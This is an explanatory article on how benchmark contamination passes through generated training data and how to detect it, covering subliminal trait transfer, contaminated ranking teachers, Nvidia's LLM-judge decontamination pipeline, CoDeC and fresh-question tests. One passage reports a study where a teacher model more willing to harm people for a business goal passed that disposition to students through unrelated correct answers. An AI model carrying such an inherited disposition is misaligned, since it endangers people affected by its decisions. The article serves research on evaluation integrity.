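*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared two student models trained on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. The student also built on Qwen2.5-7B named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, but that was up from none of 1,000 answers before training, so some of the preference transferred without a shared base model.

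Ordinary language may transfer traits between different base models better than numbers do. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk harming people in pursuit of a business goal. They had both versions answer the same science and mathematics questions and kept only the correct answers. Students with other base models inherited the difference. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harmful option in 51.5% of test scenarios after training on the more cautious version's answers, and in 28.1% after training on the other's. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and Granite showed almost none in that case.

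An attitude that affects many decisions may be easier to pass on than the answers to 198 questions. Still, Tang and Yen studied the kind of text that developers actually generate, and their results make it hard to dismiss the problem just because the generator and student come from different companies.

In the GPQA experiment, the theorem covers only the two students that were copies of the generator's original model, because models of different sizes can't have identical weights, even within one family. Yet Qwen3-0.6B gained at least as much as Qwen3-1.7B in every comparison with text. Models in a family may be similar enough for some transfer, since their developers often train the small ones on the large ones' output. The gains could also have another cause. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) finds that, even without contamination, students benefit more from generated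 text when the model that wrote it has a pretraining history similar to their own. Ruling this out requires a control with a clean generator from the same family, which Mansurov and colleagues ran on one student.

#### Would more text carry more?

Each GPQA student was trained on only 3,000 texts, whereas generated datasets often contain millions. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measured transfer of a hidden trait rose from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 6.7 with 20,000 and 8.5 with 60,000. If the transfer of benchmark knowledge also increases with dataset size, the GPQA experiment underestimates how much a large dataset could transfer.

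The generators in these experiments were also unusually contaminated, because their developers had fine-tuned them on the benchmark just before using them to generate the data. An ordinary generator would have been trained on the test items somewhere among trillions of tokens, and may have forgotten many of them, as in the experiments by Bordt and colleagues. Nobody has yet measured transfer through unrelated text from a generator exposed to the test items in this way.

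Direct contamination has a larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture that included three copies of six whole benchmarks. The model's average score was 10.8 points higher than after training on clean data of a similar size.

### Contaminated teachers in search

Kalal, Parry and MacAvaney (2024), in *Training on the Test Model*, ran a better-controlled experiment on models that rank search results. They trained pairs of teachers that were alike except that one had also seen the test data, which made up less than 0.1% of its training examples. Students then learned from one of the two teachers without seeing the test data themselves.

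Each student was trained with one of three methods. Two of them trained it to copy the scores the teacher gave to documents. The third, RankNet, used only the teacher's ranking of the documents, which is similar to what a developer can get by asking a closed model to sort them.

The table gives nDCG@10, which measures how well the top ten results are chosen and ordered, with 1 as the best score. In each cell, the first number is for students of the clean teacher and the second is for students of the contaminated one.

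| Training method | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 | TREC COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores (MarginMSE) | 0.712, 0.728 | 0.719, 0.719 | 0.610, 0.690 |
| Scores (KL divergence) | 0.704, 0.707 | 0.704, 0.713 | 0.606, 0.657 |
| Order only (RankNet) | 0.698, 0.715 | 0.705, 0.686 | 0.604, 0.718 |

On TREC COVID, a collection of medical searches, contamination raised every student's score, and the largest gain came from order alone. The gains on Deep Learning 2019 were small, and there was no consistent effect on Deep Learning 2020. The paper's significance tests compare the students with the clean teacher, not with each other, so they can't establish which of these smaller differences are real.

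The COVID gain did not make the students better at medical search in general. Their mean average precision, which measures the whole list of results, fell from about 0.16 to 0.09. The contaminated teacher had the same weakness. Kalal and colleagues suggest the cause is overfitting, which means learning the test examples too closely to do well on others.

Another of their results is harder to explain as leakage. A student whose teacher had seen the COVID data scored 0.717 on Deep Learning 2019, higher than the 0.707 of a student whose teacher had seen the 2019 data itself. With 43 queries in that test, the difference may be chance. Difficult extra examples may also make a teacher better at ranking in general, in which case part of any gain from contamination would be real ability.

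### Familiar records and better generated text

A related case comes from privacy research. Hospitals and companies often can't share their records, so researchers have a generator write artificial ones. They judge these by training a classifier on them and testing it on real records. In *SYNBENCH*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) asked whether this test overstates the quality of a generator that had already seen the real records in pretraining.

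The researchers used OLMo-2, whose training data is public, and a set of sentences from cancer research. About half of the usable sentences had appeared in OLMo-2's training data. The researchers built sets of 4,000 sentences, raising the share that had appeared in that data from 0% to 100% in one-point steps, with three sets at each step. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2 on each set, adding noise to protect privacy, and used all 303 copies to generate new sentences. They then trained two types of classifier on the generated sentences.

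Sun and colleagues report scores on a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is the result of training on the real sentences. Going from no familiar sentences to only familiar ones raised the score by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the classifier and how they combined repeated runs. The largest gain, from 39.4% to 42.8%, is a little over 2 points on the original scale. With 303 generators, the trend is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001 for all the comparisons together).

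OLMo-2 had seen the material it was supposed to imitate, not the test sentences. Even if it had also seen test sentences, that exposure was the same for every copy and can't explain the trend. The experiment therefore shows that generated data can look more useful than it would be if the generator had to learn unfamiliar records, but it does not show that test answers reached the classifiers.

The familiar and unfamiliar sentences may also differ in other ways. The familiar ones came from papers in a public training set and may be easier or more typical of the field. Separating the two explanations would require a version of OLMo-2 trained without those papers.

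### What this does to a benchmark score

A student's benchmark score can be inflated even when no search method finds test items in its generated training data and the developer correctly reports that the text is clean. This requires that the generator learned something specific to the test items, that the text carried some of it, and that the developer scored the student on the same benchmark. The second condition is more likely when the generator and student share a base model, the volume of text is large, or the student trains on logits.

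The risk is therefore highest when a company trains its small models on its large ones. For text from another company's generator, recited and reworded test items are probably the greater concern, because the evidence that they occur and raise scores is much stronger. In either case, whether a score is valid also depends on the generator's training data and, if another model wrote part of that data, on that model's training data too.

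#### Why closed generators are a problem

If the generator's training data is public, a developer can search it for test items, as Sun and colleagues did with OLMo-2. Otherwise, the developer can only prompt the model to see whether it produces them. If it does, the generator is contaminated, but if it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the generator is clean. Li and Flanigan describe such methods as having high precision and low recall.

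Release dates are not a reliable guide either. FOMC, a benchmark on central bank statements, came out after data collection for the GPT-3 models had ended, but later versions of those models did notably well on it. Li and Flanigan suspect that the benchmark's designers tried it on GPT-3 before publishing it and that OpenAI then trained on those queries. According to a survey cited in *Data Laundering*, about 42% of the papers reviewed had exposed benchmark data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in this way.

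A generator with open weights may still have seen the test, and outsiders can't search its training data if the developer hasn't released it. The K2 team used GPT-OSS-120B, for which OpenAI has released the weights but not the training data. *Data Laundering* recommends using teacher models whose training data is known, and Kalal and colleagues advise caution with closed teachers. Following this advice may mean using a weaker generator.

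Processing the text is unlikely to help much. Tang and Yen found that having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the inherited attitude. Leaving out the roughly 2% of tokens on which the two teachers would have disagreed shrank the difference between students by 29% in one case and 59% in another. But finding those tokens requires both versions of the teacher, and customers of a closed generator have only one.

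#### What a clean generator would show

The most direct test is to train the same student twice, on text from two generators that differ only in whether they have seen the benchmark. Let S₀ be the student's score before training, Sᵤ its score with the uncontaminated generator and S꜀ its score with the contaminated one. The total gain then splits into two parts:

S꜀ − S₀ = (Sᵤ − S₀) + (S꜀ − Sᵤ).

The first part is what the student would gain from the generated text even if the generator had not seen the test, and the second is the effect of the generator's exposure. For Qwen3-0.6B on GPQA, number sequences added 3.54 points, of which 2.02 came from the text itself and 1.52 from the exposure. Instructions added 5.05 points, all from the exposure. Without the control, a reader might attribute both gains to contamination.

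The test has to be large enough to be informative. If answers before and after training behave like independent guesses, detecting a 3-point difference at two standard errors takes about 1,800 answers from each student. On GPQA Diamond, that requires nine pairs of training runs, and Mansurov and colleagues had only one pair.

A clear difference between the two students would not show what the contaminated generator had passed on. Training on science questions may have made the generator better at science, in which case part of its student's higher score would reflect real ability. Testing the students on newly written questions of the same kind could show this. Another way is to train the generator on a random half of the benchmark, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with students. If the generator's student improved equally on both halves, the generator had passed on a general skill or familiarity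 with the format. Any extra gain on the half the generator had seen would be due to leaked test items. None of the experiments in this section split a benchmark this way.

For most generators that developers use, no clean version exists. Only the company that trained the generator could make one, and if the contamination happened in pretraining, the company would have to repeat most of the training. Another company's generator is a poor substitute, because the two would also differ in ability, style and how closely they resemble the student. A developer can measure the effect of contamination in small models and use the result as a rough guide, but can't subtract it from the score of a student whose generator is closed.

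## What finds more leakage than n-gram matching?

Comparing texts by meaning finds many leaks that n-gram matching misses, if a language model then checks each suspected match. In Nvidia's trials of such a filter, the checking model recognised 79% to 88% of altered test items, while n-gram matching alone found about a quarter. Some leaks cannot be found in the training text, so researchers look for them by testing the trained model itself or by giving it new questions that cannot have leaked.

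### Retrieve, then judge

Yang and colleagues searched published datasets with an early filter of this kind, the LLM decontaminator. For each test item, it retrieves the k training texts with the most similar embeddings. A strong language model, the LLM judge, then checks whether each retrieved text poses the same problem as the test item.

The retrieval step limits how many pairs the judge checks. With 1,000 test items and a million training texts, there are a billion possible pairs. If k is 10, the judge checks only 10,000 of them, and that number doesn't grow with the training set.

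The choice of k depends on the purpose. One confirmed match per test item is enough to count the affected items, but cleaning the data requires finding every match. If 40 training texts reword the same test item and k is 10, at least 30 of them remain after one pass, so the developer has to repeat the search until the judge finds nothing more. A larger k catches more in one pass, but it also gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong match.

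The filter can find only what the embeddings retrieve. Yang and colleagues point out that a translated test item's embedding will not be close to the original's unless the embedding model was trained on several languages.

### Why a similarity threshold is not enough

A filter could use less compute by skipping the judge and deleting every training text above a fixed similarity threshold, but the right threshold differs by subject. Questions on a narrow subject share so much vocabulary that unrelated ones look alike. In Yang and colleagues' example from MMLU's US history questions, embeddings hardly separate a reworded question from other questions on the subject.

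Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem while preparing a cybersecurity model at Cisco, described in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. One benchmark question asks what security issue might arise if a developer compares two strings with "==". Its similarity to a general explanation of "==" and "===" in JavaScript was above 0.75, although the explanation doesn't answer the question. They raised the threshold to 0.8 and had a judge review matches.

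They also ran four checks on public fine-tuning datasets, many of them wholly or partly generated. The 8-gram check flagged a test item if more than half of its tokens matched a training text. The table gives the percentage of each benchmark's items with a match.

| Training data | Benchmark | Exact copy | 8-gram | Embedding | Embedding, then judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | HumanEval | 0 | 0 | 58.5 | 12.8 |
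| WizardLM | HumanEval | 0 | 0 | 71.3 | 3.0 |
| Tülu 3 | HumanEval | 0 | 0 | 100 | 46.3 |
| Tülu 3 | MATH | 0 | 0.3 | 52.6 | 5.3 |
| Tülu 3 | GSM8K | 0 | 0.15 | 83.0 | 4.4 |
| OpenOrca | GSM8K | 0 | 0.08 | 90.6 | 0.8 |
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench-RCM | 83.1 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 74.9 |
| Open-Platypus | MATH | 97.8 | 42.8 | 99.8 | 91.0 |

In the first six rows, the 8-gram check found almost nothing and the embeddings flagged far too much. Of the items that the embeddings flagged in Tülu 3, the judge confirmed 46% for HumanEval but only one in 19 for GSM8K. For HumanEval, the confirmed share was only 22% in Alpaca and 4% in WizardLM. A developer would therefore have to tune the threshold for every pairing of dataset and benchmark.

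The Tülu 3 result for HumanEval is striking because one of the dataset's components, according to its name, had already been decontaminated against HumanEval. The matches may be in other components, and some are probably common exercises rather than leaks. The judge's figures may also be too low, since Weerawardhena and colleagues say the judge reviewed only a subset of the matches.

The last two rows serve as a control, because the creators of both datasets disclosed that they had used the benchmark's questions. All four checks detected the overlap. But the 8-gram check found matches for only 42.8% of the MATH items in Open-Platypus, although 97.8% were there word for word. Any overlap rule should flag an exact copy, so the program probably missed matches for a technical reason, perhaps the way it divided the training text. Testing the program on data with known leaks would reveal such a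 fault before a developer relied on a low count.

### The Nemotron 3.5 pipeline

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a fuller version of the two-stage filter, which Nvidia ran on all its fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. The pipeline has four stages:

1. **Normalisation.** The program reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips out template text that recurs across the dataset.
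2. **Retrieval.** It compares the sample with every test item by 8- and 13-word n-gram overlap and by embeddings. For the embeddings, it cuts both texts into overlapping pieces of 512 bytes and takes the highest similarity between any two pieces, so that a long sample can't hide a short copied question. Each test item gets a shortlist of at most 24 samples.
3. **Judging.** If a shortlisted pair has an embedding similarity of at least 0.75 or shares at least half of the item's n-grams, Claude Opus 4.6 labels the relationship and rates from 0 to 4 how important it is to remove the sample.
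4. **Removal.** The program deletes the sample if the judge chose a contaminating label and a severity of 3 or 4.

The contaminating labels cover copies, paraphrases, and "answer leakage", where solving the training problem also gives the answer to the test item. The low similarity threshold in the third stage is harmless by itself because it only determines which pairs go to the judge.

#### Testing the judge

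To measure recall, Nvidia created leaks by altering every question in two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (a set of command-line tasks), in 13 ways and at up to four strengths. It then mixed the altered questions with unaltered ones from similar benchmarks. A model other than the judge wrote the paraphrases and translations, so that the judge could not recognise its own style.

The judge identified 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench tasks and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions. It wrongly flagged one of the 12,763 unrelated questions. N-gram overlap found about a quarter of the altered items, mostly copies with small surface edits. Embeddings alone found 61.2% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and about half of the GPQA questions at a threshold of 0.85, which produced no false positives.

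The next table gives the percentage found by at least one of the three methods, for some of the alterations.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (verbatim copy) | 100 | 100 |
| Paraphrase | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translation | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Only the end of the question kept | 80.9 | 71.1 |
| Problem made more general | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words deleted at random | 67.1 | 55.3 |

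Paraphrases, which a 13-gram check tends to miss, were among the easiest alterations for the pipeline to find. Many of the pipeline's own misses are also less serious than they look. For example, a GPQA question with most of its words deleted may reveal nothing about the original, but it still counts as a missed leak in the trial.

But the trial doesn't test the shortlist. The totals imply 49 altered versions of each question, so with 24 shortlist places per question the pipeline could not have found more than half of them. Nvidia must have relaxed the limit or applied it to smaller batches.

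#### What the pipeline removed

The pipeline deleted 20,671 samples (14,793 from fine-tuning and 5,878 from reinforcement learning), about 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 1,808 test items (6.0% of the total) in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. MMLU-Pro accounted for 1,254 of these items, about a tenth of that benchmark. A quarter of MATH-500 had matches, as did about 15% of IFBench (instruction following) and KernelBench (code for graphics chips). The eight benchmarks without matches were mostly recent ones that test agents or expert knowledge.

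A 13-gram check would have missed some of the matches. Several MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese, and some of those asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. A student that learns to solve such a problem has also learned the original answer. Terminal-Bench tasks, by contrast, appeared almost word for word, with different file paths and some added instructions.

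There were about 11 deleted samples for every matched test item. This is close enough to the limit of 24 to suggest that the shortlists for some popular items were full. If so, more copies may remain in the data.

#### What it cost

The published figures suggest that the judge checked roughly 720,000 pairs. If 1,808 items are 6.0% of the total, the 30 benchmarks have about 30,000 items, each with 24 candidates. Nvidia reports that the judge found severe contamination in around 3% of the pairs it checked, which would be about 21,600 pairs and fits the number of deleted samples. Checking every possible pair would have taken roughly 690 billion calls (23 million samples times 30,000 items).

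A company like Nvidia can afford several hundred thousand calls to a leading model, but a university group would find them expensive. For pretraining data, the number of embeddings also becomes a problem. A trillion tokens of English is about four trillion bytes, so starting a new piece every 256 bytes, as Nvidia does, would produce around 16 billion embeddings.

Developers may therefore use different search methods for different datasets. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for devices such as robots, describes using 5-grams to search the pretraining data and embeddings to search the much smaller fine-tuning set. An LLM judge and then a person reviewed the fine-tuning pairs with a similarity above 0.8. Benchmark scores changed little after the cleaning.

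#### What it cannot see

The pipeline compares only problem statements, so it misses a leaked solution that appears without its question. It also covers only the later stages of training. Before those stages, Nvidia trained both models on a trillion tokens to match the output probabilities of larger Nemotron models. If a larger model learned test items, some of the benefit could pass to the smaller one, and no search of the fine-tuning data would reveal it.

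Test items can also influence generated data without the generator seeing them. In *OPTIMSYN*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write instructions for a generator. They rewarded it based on an estimate of how much each generated question would improve the student on a validation set, which is a set of questions set aside for tuning. In medicine, they used the official test portion of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, as the validation set. MedQA was also one of the benchmarks they used to score the student.

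Fan and colleagues checked for overlap between the validation set and the benchmarks. For MedQA, exact matching gave a contamination score of 0 and embeddings gave 0.009. Scores that low make sense only if the student's MedQA result came from questions outside the validation set, but the paper doesn't say which ones. If the questions were the same, the test would have steered the generator towards whatever raised the test score, and a filter might still find no test items in the generated questions.

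### Testing the trained model

#### CoDeC

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC, a test that needs no access to the training data. A model that was not trained on a benchmark usually predicts the wording of a question better when another question from the same benchmark comes before it, because the earlier question shows the style and format. A model that was trained on the benchmark gains little from the added question, which may even disrupt its recall.

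For each item x, CoDeC computes

Δ(x) = average log-probability of x's tokens after another item − the same average without it.

The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative. If an extra example makes 850 of 1,000 questions less predictable, the score is 85%. A hundred items are enough for a stable estimate.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with public training data. It scored a dataset the model had trained on higher than an unseen one 99.9% of the time. Three older methods, based on how probable the model finds the text, did so 76% to 90% of the time. Nearly all training datasets scored above 80%, and nearly all unseen ones below 60%. Very varied datasets tend to score higher even when unseen, so the researchers recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark and looking for outliers.

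These cases were easier to detect than a typical leak because the training datasets were large collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while a leaked benchmark may occur only a few times among trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning a model directly on a dataset also raised the score above 90%, but that too exposes the model heavily to the data.

CoDeC has an advantage for generated data because it doesn't depend on exact wording. Fine-tuning on cropped or otherwise altered MMLU questions raised the CoDeC score on the originals. But fine-tuning on some MMLU questions also produced a high score on others that the model had not seen, so a student could get a high score after training on many MMLU-style exercises from a clean generator. Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score does not prove that the benchmark was in the training data.

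A large generator may have learned some test items even if its score is low. The largest models generally scored lowest, which Zawalski and colleagues take as a sign that these models rely less on memory. But in the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, larger models gained more from the same leaked questions.

CoDeC also fails on some models. GPT-OSS-20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its chat training makes it tend to end any ordinary text and start a dialogue. The K2 team's generator was the larger model in the same family, so CoDeC may not work on it either.

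#### Older probes

Zhang and colleagues describe three other tests that need only the model and the benchmark. The first gives the model the benchmark's name and the start of a question and checks whether it produces the exact continuation. The second looks for words to which the model assigns a very low probability, since memorised text should have few of them. The third checks whether the model assigns the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one.

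These tests work better on a generator than on its student. A generator that trained on the benchmark's own file may have learned the wording and order of the questions, but its student sees scattered and often reworded questions, which preserve neither. As Yang and colleagues note, a model trained on variations of a test item will not complete the original. The tests are also easy to defeat, because a developer can fine-tune a model not to reveal its training data.

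### New questions

#### GSM1k

Writing new questions is the most direct way to find out whether a score depends on leaked ones. In 2024, the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K. People wrote about 1,200 problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models and matched their difficulty to the originals'. The company kept most of the problems private.

Some models did worse on the new problems, by up to 13 percentage points in the first version of the study and 8 in a revised version. Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained largely on generated data, and Mistral's models were among those that did worse at almost every size. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop.

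The Phi result fits the concern about contaminated generators but doesn't confirm it. A generator might have reproduced GSM8K test questions, or Microsoft might have commissioned many questions that were more like GSM8K than GSM1k. The drop at Mistral shows that other developers had similar problems.

Small gaps mean little, even with tests of this size. For a model that solves 80% of both sets, the standard error of the difference is

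√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,319 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,205) = 0.016,

or 1.6 points. A drop of 8 points is hard to attribute to chance, but a drop of 2 is not.

#### Dated questions

A replica like GSM1k is expensive, and it stays useful only while it is secret. Many newer tests instead use questions that are published regularly for other purposes. The AIME mathematics competition has new problems every year, and LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with their release dates. In 2023, Yang and colleagues called for "one-time exams" of this kind, with Codeforces contests as a model.

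Test questions chosen because they are recent soon become old. For its 2026 Nemotron 3.5 report, Nvidia used LiveCodeBench problems released between August 2024 and May 2025, more than a year earlier. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of how models depend on one another, found that a Nemotron training configuration used an earlier version of LiveCodeBench to monitor reinforcement learning, and that Nvidia also reported LiveCodeBench results. Even if a model never trains on the problems, its developer may choose settings that improve its results on them.

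When a student model trains on generated data, the test questions have to be newer than both the student's own cutoff date and the training data of every model that contributed text. Suppose a student's web data ends in 2024, but a generator trained in 2026 wrote the rest. Questions from a 2025 competition won't be in the web data, but they may be in the generator's training data.

Private tests can also leak, because testing a commercial model requires sending the questions to its operator, whose next model may be used to generate training data.

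#### Control benchmarks

A new test may simply be harder than the old one. A tester can allow for this by giving both tests to a reference model that has not seen the old one, such as an older model with public training data. The quantity of interest is then

excess drop = (student's old score − new score) − (reference model's old score − new score).

If the student falls from 84% to 76% and the reference model from 70% to 67%, the student's excess drop is 8 − 3 = 5 points. This correction is rough, because different questions may be hard for a stronger and a weaker model.

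Testing a model on new questions in the same style reveals only what it learned about particular test items. In the MuSR experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, most of the gain from semantic duplicates carried over to mysteries that the student had not seen in any form, so a newly written set of MuSR mysteries would have shown a similar gain and given the tester little sign of a problem. To detect such narrow practice, the tester needs a control benchmark that tests the same skill in a different format, such as detective puzzles with free-form answers.

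### Which methods could reveal a contaminated generator?

A two-stage filter on the generator's output can find test items that the generator recites or rewords. A match is the strongest evidence of leakage when the two texts share details that nobody would invent independently, such as names, numbers and a misprint. A match on a common exercise is much weaker evidence.

The developer can also test the generator directly, for example by asking it to complete test items through an ordinary chat interface. CoDeC normally requires token probabilities, which open-weight models provide. For a closed model, the developer would have to estimate them from repeated answers, which makes the result noisier. Comparing the generator's scores on old and new questions requires neither weights nor training data, so it also works for closed models.

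None of these tests shows that the contamination reached the student. The developer has to compare the student's scores on old and new questions to establish that. This comparison can detect even an advantage that passed through unrelated text, because it measures the student's performance. But the gains in the GPQA experiments were too small to detect reliably with a test as short as GPQA Diamond. A student's drop on new questions also doesn't identify the source of the contamination, which could be the generator, the web data or a public dataset. If the generator has the same drop and a student trained without its text has none, the generator is the likely cause.

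### Should developers publish overlap figures?

Zhang and colleagues argue that any developer who reports a score on a public benchmark should also publish either the training data or figures on its overlap with the test. They compare this to reporting a confidence interval with a statistical result. Nine models in their survey met this standard, four with open training data and five with published figures. Three of the developers provided information only after Zhang and colleagues contacted them.

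An overlap figure reveals very little about the training data, so a company's wish to protect that data as a commercial asset is a weak reason to withhold the figure. If a company publishes only the figure, though, readers have to trust its calculation. Open projects can publish more detail. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* reports that the developers of MegaMath, a mathematics dataset, released a separate decontamination file for each benchmark, so others can see what they excluded.

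The compute required is a stronger objection to judging every dataset than to publishing a figure. An n-gram scan takes little compute, and a developer could run the judge on just the fine-tuning data and a random sample of the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues also ask for figures only on the benchmarks the developer chooses to report.

Developers can publish a figure without deleting anything. If they do delete matches, using a judge keeps the loss of useful text small. Nvidia lost 0.09% of its samples. The GSM8K rows for Tülu 3 and OpenOrca suggest that an embedding threshold without a judge would have removed much more legitimate practice material.

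A contamination figure means little without the method behind it. The share of HumanEval with a match in Tülu 3 is 0%, 46% or 100%, depending on the check, and a company has an obvious reason to prefer the check that gives 0%. Zhang and colleagues let developers choose their own method. They had tried to organise a common protocol with shared benchmarks and scripts, and some developers, including Meta and Cohere, showed interest. The protocol did not spread, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of incentives.

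For generated data, a useful disclosure would also name the generator and state what its developer has published about the generator's training data. The filter may also depend on other models. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* points out that when Nvidia uses an embedding model from Alibaba to remove texts similar to test items, that model determines which data stays in. If the model fails to place a translation of a test item near the original, the translation never reaches the judge and counts as clean in the published figure.
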